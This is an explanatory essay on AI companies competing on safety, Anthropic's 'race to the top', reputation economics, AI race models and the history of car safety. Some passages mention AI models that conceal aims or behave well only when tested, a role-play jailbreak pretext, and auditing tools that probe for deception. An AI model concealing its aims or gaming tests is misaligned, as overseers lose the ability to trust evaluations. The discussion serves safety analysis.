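# Safety as a brand differentiator and the "race to the top" among AI companies

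## What competing on AI safety means

Frontier companies are the few that train the most capable general AI models of their time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best known, and its competitors include Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. These companies compete mostly on capability and price, but some also compete on safety. A company can present its models as the least likely to mislead users, act against their developers' intentions or help somebody build a weapon, in the hope of winning business, staff and political goodwill.

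Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in competing on safety. Its leaders also claim that a careful company that does well commercially will push its rivals to be careful too. They call this a "race to the top", in contrast to a "race to the bottom", in which each company skimps on safety for fear that a less scrupulous competitor will get to market first.

### How Anthropic began

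Dario Amodei, then vice president for research at OpenAI, resigned in late 2020 with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and the seven founded Anthropic in early 2021. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the siblings said they had wanted an organisation devoted entirely to one research bet, which was to train large models and do safety research on them. Dario Amodei was more direct in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, saying the founders had not felt that OpenAI's leadership was taking safety seriously.

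Safety was probably not Amodei's only reason for leaving OpenAI. Perrigo's 2024 *Time* profile, *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, cites a person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Former employees gave Nolan a similar account in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), and some added that Altman and Amodei had clashed personally.

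*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to the US Senate, gives three reasons why people who fear AI would build it. The benefits could be very large, adversaries would take over the technology if American companies gave it up, and the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often require powerful AI. The third reason matters most here. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers who stay behind the frontier cannot study them. The race to the top also needs frontier models because rivals have little reason to imitate a company that is losing.

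Anthropic is keeping up with its competitors. It grew from about 50 employees in the summer of 2022 to more than 5,000 by November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. Nolan puts its market value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading, but it later fell towards $1 trillion.

### The phrase and the theory behind it

The idea is older than the phrase. On the 2022 podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead, set a good example, and encourage other developers to do the same. A year later, the company said in *Core views* that it would make "externally legible commitments" (promises an outsider could check) not to develop more capable models unless it could meet safety standards. Matuschak objected in *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of notes on that statement, that it did not explain why other labs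 would take any notice. The statement hints at one reason, which is that other developers may invest in alignment research (work on getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is checking) if it turns out to make models more valuable.

Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023 is among the earliest dated uses of the phrase "race to the top" for AI safety. He told the senators that the safety measures in Claude 2, which Anthropic had just launched, contributed to such a race, and that he hoped others would raise the bar further. He also proposed that the law require new models to pass safety tests before release. He expected companies to compete to be the first able to deploy safely under such rules, which would make the law a much stronger incentive than reputation.

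Anthropic has since made the idea the fourth of its seven published values, and *Making AI systems you can rely on* included it by June 2025. The company's current page defines it as a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". A spokesperson quoted by Nolan adds the condition that the careful company must also succeed commercially.

The theory describes a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. A company acts carefully, usually at some disadvantage to itself. Outsiders notice and reward it. Rivals see the reward and copy the practice, until even the least careful company in the industry is more careful than it would otherwise have been.

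Amodei's favourite illustration is interpretability, research that tries to read what a model is computing from its internal workings. He told the story in November 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Anthropic funded the research for three or four years without any commercial use for it. The work attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic. Other companies then formed interpretability teams, some because they were inspired, he said, and others because they did not want to look like the irresponsible one. As they caught up, Anthropic's advantage shrank, and it had to find another area to lead in.

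The story is appealing, but it comes from an interested party. Several of Anthropic's founders had done interpretability research at OpenAI and Google Brain before 2021, as they recalled on the 2022 podcast, so those companies did not first learn of the subject from Anthropic. Competition for recruits may still have led them to spend more on it.

Amodei described the underlying problem to Perrigo as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory scenario, each of two parties does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For AI companies, betrayal means skimping on safety and releasing early. The race to the top is an attempt to change these incentives. If outsiders reward care enough to outweigh what a company loses by being careful, then being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the companies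 don't need an agreement.

### Who can reward a careful company

Everything then hangs on the outsiders, and they see very different things.

Business customers see in their own work whether a model makes things up, refuses reasonable requests or breaks down. An article from *The Economist* that Mint reprinted in 2025 said that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that safety "sells well" to them because they want AI they can trust and rely on. But these customers are mostly paying for reliability, which overlaps with protection against catastrophe but isn't the same. Consumers judge more by the news. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon.

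Recruits are probably better judges than either. Many can read the research papers and question their prospective colleagues, and they have scarce skills that they can withhold. Investors see growth figures and business plans, and they care about safety to the extent that it affects those. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Venture Partners, a large backer of Anthropic, told *The Economist* that the focus on safety would pay off on the day models go off the rails. On that view, a reputation for safety is something like insurance against an event that has not yet happened.

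Governments can test a model before its release if the developer gives them access, as Anthropic agreed to do for the American and British AI safety institutes. They alone can reward a company by turning its practice into a rule that binds its competitors. Journalists see published policies, leaked messages and broken promises, and their reporting matters mainly because the other groups read it.

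Neither the developer nor any of these observers sees everything. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that company researchers and government institutes can test a model before release, but that nobody truly knows what it can do until a million people are using it.

### Three claims under one name

People often mean different things when they argue about the race to the top. One claim is that safety is profitable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show in business that "a safer technology makes more money". He could be right without any rival changing its practices, because cautious buyers might choose Anthropic while everyone else buys elsewhere. The goals of selling safety and spreading it also conflict somewhat, since a practice no longer sets a company apart once every competitor has adopted it.

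The claim that rivals copy safety practices is separate and harder to establish. Amodei said in 2025 that other companies "all followed suit" within months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them. Dubach (2026) replies in *Two Anthropics* that similar policies may have come from similar regulatory pressure on all the companies, which makes the claim of influence difficult to falsify. The Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI innovation and safety* presents an accord on deceptive AI in the 2024 elections, which at least 20 other companies joined, as a sign that others were taking note of Anthropic's stance, but companies sign such accords for many reasons. *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that the ordinary pressure to release new models already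 gives developers strong reasons to build alignment tools. If so, rivals might have improved without a safety-minded competitor to copy.

Copying safety practices may not reduce the risks that matter most. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that customers get upset when a model is untrustworthy and that competition then pushes companies to fix it, but argues that more pressure to be safe does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Improving the average company does little to prevent a catastrophe that a single developer could cause. Amodei made a similar concession in 2023, warning that even if the responsible developers succeeded, bad actors could build their own systems, steal a model or repurpose an openly released one.

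Law could close that gap, and the two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Amodei hoped, according to Perrigo, that Anthropic's voluntary policy would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo that it was not a bad thing for companies to publish such policies, but that the policies could easily give way to the profit motive and that governments now had to act. The main disagreement is over whether voluntary policies bring regulation closer. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their promises law.

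### Visible and hidden safety work

A chatbot's refusal to help with a bank robbery is visible safety work because anyone, including customers, regulators and journalists, can test it. A few tests, however, don't show much about how reliably the chatbot refuses. The Amodeis pointed out in 2022 that a user might pretend to be a video game character who wants to rob a bank, and that the number of such pretexts is practically endless. But an outsider who finds one that works can publish it, which gives the company a reason to respond.

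If a model behaves well because it has learned to conceal its abilities or aims, talking to it will not reveal this. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to look inside the model, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". Anthropic announced a step towards this in May 2024. Its researchers had identified millions of "features", combinations of artificial neurons that stand for single concepts, inside a version of Claude, and could change the model's behaviour by switching them on and off. Research of this kind is hidden safety work even when the company publishes papers about it, because outsiders cannot readily check whether the method would detect such concealment or how hard the company looked for it before its latest release.

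Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Core views* between "alignment capabilities", new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which examines whether those methods work. The company notes that the first kind is often economically valuable. It gives buyers a more pleasant and dependable product, while alignment science may only show them that the training methods don't work.

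A company that depends on its reputation has a reason to favor work that outsiders can see and judge over work they can't. This tendency is called legibility bias, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. For example, a manager choosing between two candidates for one job may hire the one who will improve something customers notice, without seeing the choice as a sacrifice of safety.

The damage this bias does depends on how difficult alignment is. In the most optimistic scenarios *Core views* describes, existing methods such as training on human ratings of a model's answers are already largely sufficient, so a company that improves its models' visible behaviour is doing most of the necessary work. In harder scenarios, safety depends on alignment science, the part of safety work with the fewest paying customers. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic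 one until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour today is weak evidence about which scenario is true.

Better measurement could make some hidden safety work visible. The AEI essay describes Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through long, realistic scenarios to try to draw out deception or sabotage. A separate model then scores the exchange. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomed such tools because they supply "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that researchers can raise step by step. Companies can publish their scores, and rivals can try to beat them. But a score helps only to the extent that it tracks actual safety, and a model that behaved well only during tests would also score well.

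### Four questions for any case

Plenty of episodes look like a race to the top from a distance. Four questions help to tell which of them support the theory:

- What was visible, and to whom?
- What did it cost the company?
- Did rivals follow, and would they have done so anyway?
- Did hidden safety work gain anything?

Anthropic's first big product decision won it credit for safety but did not lead rivals to hold back. In the summer of 2022 the company had a working version of Claude and chose not to release it. Amodei has since said that he was unsure of its safety and did not want to set off a race. The decision later became public, and Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. By Perrigo's estimate, it probably cost the company billions of dollars. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race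 began anyway. Anthropic says that it used the model for safety research in the meantime, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

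## When a safety reputation pays for work that buyers cannot see

Anthropic's account of what it did with the unreleased Claude in 2022 raises an old problem in economics, in which a seller claims to have done something valuable and the buyer can't tell whether the claim is true. Economists have studied such markets since the 1970s and found that a good reputation can keep a seller honest without legal enforcement, but only if the reputation is profitable enough and sellers who cheat run a real risk of getting caught.

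### What buyers can check

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni 1973) added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are a standard example. The car may run well afterwards, but the driver still doesn't know whether it needed the new part, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006) notes that this worry remains after the bill is paid.

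An AI model has qualities of every kind. Its price is a search quality. Its reliability is mostly an experience quality, because a law firm that uses a model for a month will find out how often it invents court cases.

Buyers can only partly check how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to break its developer's rules. They can try known jailbreaks before signing a contract, but not ones that haven't been invented yet. Most customers also learn little about the safeguards from ordinary use, because they don't ask for help with things like building a weapon. They depend instead on outsiders who publish successful attacks.

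Whether a model has concealed aims is a credence quality, because even a year of good service tells the customer very little about it.

Unlike a mechanic, who knows whether he fitted the part, an AI developer may not know whether its own model conceals anything. Developers who skimp on this kind of safety mostly do so by not searching thoroughly, which is harder to prove than fraud and easier to do with a clear conscience.

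### What a good name has to earn

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when a firm will keep a promise of high quality that no court can enforce. In its model, a firm cares only about money. It can sell shoddy goods at the high-quality price until one customer notices, and then all customers know and stop buying. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm cheats, because it earns nothing on the future sales it would lose.

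Firms therefore need a price above cost to keep quality high. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay to make cheating unattractive. Firms compete for it by spending on things that lose their value if the firm's name is ruined, such as advertising or an expensive sign, which gives them more to lose by cheating. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that the premium has to deter firms from cutting quality, and that it also repays the cost of building a reputation.

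A short calculation shows how large the premium must be. Suppose an AI company earns a premium of P dollars a year from its good name and could save S dollars a year by quietly skimping on safety. Each year it skimps, outsiders find out with probability d, and the company then loses all its profit permanently. It discounts future income at a yearly rate r, so at 10% a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents today.

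If the company stays honest, it collects P every year forever, which is worth P/r today. If it skimps, it collects P + S each year until outsiders find out. That income is worth (P + S)/(r + d), because the risk of exposure shrinks future income in the same way as discounting does. Honesty pays if

P/r ≥ (P + S)/(r + d)

Multiplying out gives rP + dP ≥ rP + rS. The term rP cancels, which leaves

P ≥ rS/d

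Shapiro's earlier draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives an equivalent formula for qualities that buyers often fail to detect, with safety features as the example.

If r is 10% and S is $100 million, a premium of $20 million a year is enough to keep the company honest when skimping has a 50% chance of being discovered each year. If the chance is 2%, the premium must be $500 million, and as d approaches zero, the required premium grows without limit. The 50% chance might apply to a chatbot that invents facts, and the 2% chance to a half-hearted search for a model's concealed aims, though nobody knows the true probabilities.

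A company that investors value at around a trillion dollars could conceivably earn half a billion dollars a year from its good name. But it could also save far more than $100 million by skimping, so the ratio matters more than the amount. At a 2% chance of exposure, the company must earn five times as much from its good name as it would save by skimping. Only profit that it would lose along with its good name counts towards P, so a customer who would stay after a scandal because the model writes good code adds nothing. If exposure cost the company only half of its premium, the premium would have to be twice as large.

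There are further reasons to think the formula overstates the incentive for hidden safety work. It assumes that exposure has immediate consequences, but news spreads slowly and some people forget. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation works only imperfectly because it rewards quality with a delay. Buyers also pay for safety mainly to protect themselves, while much of the harm from a catastrophic AI failure would fall on people who had not bought the product.

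Klein and Leffler mention a more troubling case in a footnote. If everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, no premium can keep it honest in its last period, because it has no future sales to lose. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay extra in that period. The same reasoning then applies to the period before it, and so on back to the first, so customers never pay the premium. A company that expected to build, by a known date, a system so powerful that it no longer needed its customers would be in much the same position. Uncertainty about the date helps, since a firm that might have many years of business ahead still has future sales to protect.

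On the other hand, real managers may value honesty for its own sake, a possibility Klein and Leffler deliberately exclude. A company whose founders care about alignment would do some hidden work even if the premium were zero. The formula gives the premium needed to keep a purely commercial company honest, which is a useful standard because investors can replace founders.

### How a safety brand can divide the budget

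Even a company that spends generously on safety might spend the money on the wrong things. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measurable tasks, employees neglect the others, and a bigger bonus can make the overall result worse. Public praise for safety may similarly lead an AI company to neglect safety work that outsiders cannot see.

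A simplified version of their idea makes the effect easy to calculate. A company divides a safety budget B between visible work v and hidden work h, and its total reward is

a√v + b√h, where v + h = B

Here a measures how strongly visible work is rewarded, and b measures the same for hidden work. The reward for hidden work might come from recruits who can judge the research, or from the founders' own satisfaction. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times the work brings only twice the reward.

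The company does best when an extra dollar brings the same reward in either use, which means a/(2√v) = b/(2√h). Rearranging gives h/v = b²/a². Together with v + h = B, this means that

h = B × b²/(a² + b²)

The table gives an example with invented figures. The company starts with a = 10, b = 5 and a budget of 100, and then becomes known for safety.

| Situation | a | b | Budget | Hidden work | Share of budget |
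|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it has a safety brand | 10 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| The brand doubles the reward for visible work and the budget | 20 | 5 | 200 | 11.8 | 5.9% |
| The budget grows further | 20 | 5 | 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| The budget grows further still | 20 | 5 | 500 | 29.4 | 5.9% |
| Publication doubles the reward for hidden work | 20 | 10 | 200 | 40 | 20% |

When the brand doubles both the safety budget and the reward for visible work, a, hidden work falls from 20 to 11.8. The ratio of visible to hidden work grows with the square of a, so it quadruples while the budget only doubles. The budget would have to reach 340 to bring hidden work back to 20.

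Beyond that point, the amount of hidden work rises while its share of the safety budget falls. With a budget of 500, the company does nearly 50% more hidden work than it did at the beginning, but spends less than 6% of its safety budget on it. A critic who points to the falling share and a defender who points to the number of researchers could both be right. If a fixed amount of research would solve alignment, the amount matters more than the share. But if every more capable model needs more checking than the last, even a growing amount may fall behind.

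The last row shows the hopeful case, in which b also rises because the company publishes its alignment research and the right people admire it. Doubling b to 10 with a budget of 200 raises hidden work to 40, twice the original amount.

The model is crude, and two of its simplifications make the brand look worse than it may be. It treats visible and hidden work as competing for the same money, although some research serves both purposes. It also assumes that the brand does not affect b, although a company known for safety probably attracts people who insist on doing hidden work. But the central result still holds to some degree. A bigger reward for visible work helps hidden work only if it brings in enough extra money, or if some of the credit reaches the hidden work itself.

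### What happens when rivals are close behind

So far the company has faced customers but no competitor racing against it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build a transformative system first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it compactly.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Every team values a disaster at zero. "Enmity", which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

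If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability, Δ, divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is worth 1 if no disaster follows, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore accepts defeat if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety that meets this condition.

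With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If the enmity doubles to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25. At the original enmity, a lead of 0.4 would allow full safety.

This gives some support to Anthropic's belief that a careful company should stay at the frontier, because only a team with a lead can be careful and still win. It is less encouraging for today's market, where several companies have AI systems of similar strength. The model has no customers who might reward safety, but a good reputation could still help by lowering the enmity. Rivals who trusted the leader to use its victory well would have less reason to gamble. Bova and colleagues suggest a more concrete way to lower the enmity, in which companies pledge part of any enormous profit to good causes. If all of them valued those causes as much as winning, a pledge of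 half the profit would halve the enmity.

How long the race lasts also matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers who copy whatever strategy pays best. Unsafe developers move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and in any round others may catch them and deprive them of that round's payoff. When the race is short and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the result depends on the risk of a setback:

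- Below 33%, developers choose unsafe work, and as a group they are better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, the danger to themselves is great enough that safe work spreads.

The chance of getting caught doesn't appear in these thresholds, because one lost payoff is trivial next to the final prize. In a long race, the regular payoffs matter more than the prize, and safe developers prevail if either detection or a setback is likely enough. Reputation has much the same weakness here as in Klein and Leffler's footnote. It disciplines companies that expect many more years of ordinary business, but becomes less effective as the race nears its end.

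These mathematical results concern imaginary players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to act for a company developing technology in competition with the other. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

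The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Players chose the unsafe option more often than not, and a higher risk reduced this only a little, from 64% of the time at a 10% risk to about 56% at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. A separate test of each player's appetite for gambling didn't predict how they played.

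The rival's previous choice was a much better predictor. In the simplest version of the analysis that includes it, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players in the lead, but in the full statistical models this holds clearly only for rounds after both players chose safe. Even in those rounds, the effect is statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The Future of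 Life Institute, whose founder wants binding rules for AI companies, helped fund the work.

The copying is the more solid result, and it fits the idea of a race to the top better than the paper's title suggests. If people follow a rival into unsafe choices, they may also follow one into safe choices. The experiment had no customers, recruits or journalists to reward the safe player, so it tested imitation without the incentive that Amodei relies on. However, the players saw each other's choice after every round. An AI company can see and copy a rival's decision to publish a policy or delay a model, but it can't see how hard the rival searched for concealed aims.

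### The companies that do not follow

Even if many companies copy a safety practice, others may not. Steven Adler, whose essay, mentioned earlier, warns against relying on a race to the top, argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that developers need minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor". Adler is a safety researcher who left OpenAI and called the global race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

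Adler uses the term "adoption problem" for the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. He points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed a race to the top would be enough by itself.

How serious the problem is depends on where the danger comes from. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If four of them copy better practices and cut their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to 2.8%, a large improvement even though the fifth did nothing. But if the fifth was reckless from the start, with a risk of 10%, and the other four were at 0.5% each, the total is 11.8%. Making those four ten times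 safer lowers it only to 10.2%. The race to the top does the most good among similar companies, and reputation is least likely to change the one that differs most.

The best reply to Adler comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's version of the race model, in which only the winner's safety matters because the losers never deploy a transformative system. If so, a careful company with a long lead could make the world safe without persuading its rivals to be careful. The reply is logically sound, but it needs a long lead and a single decisive winner. Adler's objection stands as long as several companies release models that could do comparable harm.

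Another reply is that careful companies make safety cheaper for other companies. The AEI essay describes how measured misalignment fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, once automated audits gave developers a score to improve. A company that hesitates to pay for research may still use a tool someone else built. But the essay also calls xAI "a different story altogether", so its evidence for competition includes a company that lagged behind.

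Adler's floor and Anthropic's race can also support each other, as Shapiro's 1980 analysis of minimum quality standards shows. A legal minimum limits how much a company can save by skimping on safety. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of exposure, a law that cut the possible saving from $100 million to $40 million would reduce the necessary premium from $500 million to $200 million. With such a law, a reputation too weak to prevent cheating by itself might be strong enough.

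Shapiro finds that a higher minimum standard reduces the value of a company's existing reputation, since buyers have less to fear from its competitors. By that logic, a company that markets itself as safe and also lobbies for strict rules gives up part of its advantage. But Shapiro assumes that all firms have the same costs, so his model can't account for rules that burden small competitors more than large ones.

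## How car makers came to compete on safety

Car makers have sold safety under all the conditions discussed so far: when only reputation rewarded it, when the law set minimum standards, and when outsiders published test scores. Crash statistics show the results. Crash protection is close to a credence good, because most buyers never have the serious crash that would reveal how well it works.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

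American car makers in the early 1950s advertised style and horsepower and avoided mentioning crashes. Ford broke with this in September 1955, when it launched its 1956 models with a set of safety features called Lifeguard Design. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, traces the features to crash research at Cornell University and Ford. The Cornell researchers had found that, contrary to popular belief, people thrown out of a car fared much worse than those who stayed inside.

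Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly when the driver hit it. Lap belts and a padded dashboard were optional and together cost $25. Making belts standard would have cost Ford more than $37.5 million, which exceeded its whole advertising budget. Ford raised that budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. Dealers received brochures that compared crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets.

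Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand, outsold Ford that season. In January 1956 Ford's managers ordered the publicity department to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

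The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, on the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence of a sales disaster.

The safety options sold well for new features. By Ford's count, 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts, though Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2% for belts. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that the company had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

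None of this proves that safety won Ford many customers, since buyers who had already chosen a Ford may have just added a cheap belt. Some Ford officials claimed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars, but that is hard to check. Chevrolet had new styling that year and Ford had almost none, so it is unclear whether Ford would have done worse without the campaign.

GM's response is more interesting for the race to the top. The company had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late 1955 it was offering them. Ronan credits Ford's advertising for the change, although Chrysler had announced belts in April, before Ford's campaign began. He also repeats a claim by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that a GM executive complained to Ford that December, which would mean GM was trying to stop its rival while copying it.

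The copies were often poor. Early in 1956, the testing organisation Consumers Union examined 39 brands of seat belt and found that two-thirds, including belts GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, failed to meet minimum performance standards. Customers could not tell by looking at a belt whether it would hold.

### Volvo and the three-point belt

Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, had lost a relative in a crash partly because of a badly designed belt. In 1958 he hired Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab. Bohlin's three-point belt holds both the chest and the hips, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand. Volvo made it standard in the front seats of cars sold in the Nordic countries in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. Volvo says it immediately opened the patent to every car maker.

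It is unclear how much Volvo gave up by doing so. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether the belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed. Volvo also wasn't alone in promoting belts. Engineers at Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company, had designed a diagonal belt that was standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s.

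Volvo built its reputation partly by collecting evidence. It started investigating crashes of its own cars in 1958, and in 1967 it published results from more than 28,000 accidents, in which the three-point belt prevented roughly half or more of injuries. Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, also toured the United States to explain it. But Volvo says customers were sceptical at first, so the belt was not an immediate selling point.

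Seat belts spread through Swedish cars well before the law required people to wear them. More than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had them by 1961, according to the German patent office's article *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. Many of these belts were probably of Vattenfall's type, so the credit doesn't belong to Volvo alone.

American makers were slower to adopt the three-point belt. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review for the US road safety agency NHTSA, reports that Wisconsin required lap belts in the front of new cars from 1961, that about half the states had similar laws by 1964, and that domestic makers made front lap belts standard around then. According to the same review, three-point belts became standard only with the 1974 models, when a federal rule required them. By then Volvo had been selling them in America for a decade,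 and any competitor could have used the design.

Seat belts save lives only if people wear them, and laws did the most to increase belt use. Bohlin (1977) reports in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* that only 25–30% of people in the front seats of Swedish Volvos wore belts in 1965–66. More convenient belts and a reminder signal helped raise this to about 70% in the newest models. After Sweden made wearing belts compulsory in January 1975, the average rose above 90%. The law covered only the front seats, and about 6% of people in the back wore belts that year. Germany made wearing belts compulsory in 1976, but according to DPMA, only around 60% of people wore them until the government introduced a fine in 1984, after which the rate passed 90%.

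These figures also undermine Ronan's estimate that a ten-year delay in adopting belts after Ford's retreat caused 200,000 deaths. He relies on Ford's prediction that belts in every car would halve road deaths, which would require nearly everyone to wear them. Kahane finds that wearing a lap belt in the front seat of a car cuts the risk of death by only 27%.

Volvo may have had more influence on lawmakers than on its rivals. Bohlin believed that the 1967 study was decisive when American regulators considered whether to keep a shoulder belt requirement, and again when Australian governments made seat belt use compulsory. He had a stake in that claim, but officials plausibly used the best crash data they had. This fits Amodei's hope that voluntary practice will inspire regulation better than it fits his account of rivals copying one another to avoid looking irresponsible.

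### Published crash ratings

A legal minimum gives buyers no way to tell an adequate car from an excellent one. Starting with the 1979 models, the US government's New Car Assessment Program published crash test results that let buyers compare cars. Its testers crashed cars into a solid barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal test of the time, with belted dummies that measured the forces on the head, chest and thighs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began its own frontal crash ratings in 1995, and Euro NCAP has published ratings for European buyers since 1997.

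Designs soon changed. In the programme's first year, fewer than a quarter of cars kept the forces on the dummies within the regulators' limits, but more than 60% of the 1986–91 models did. Kahane describes how manufacturers could study films of the tests, see what the dummy's head was hitting and fix the problem. They stopped belts from unwinding too far, for example, and kept the steering wheel away from the driver's face. Manufacturers made these changes while the published results were still technical measurements, before the government introduced its five-star scale in 1994.

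A better test score does not necessarily mean fewer deaths, so NHTSA looked at fatal head-on collisions between two cars whose drivers both wore belts. Both cars go through essentially the same crash, so it matters little which driver was more careful beforehand. After adjusting for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, the agency found that drivers of 1983–86 models were 20% less likely to die than drivers of 1979–82 models.

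NHTSA was judging its own programme, but it had good reason to credit the ratings, because no major new rule on frontal crashes took effect in those years and air bags were not yet common. Kahane limits the result to belted drivers in collisions between cars.

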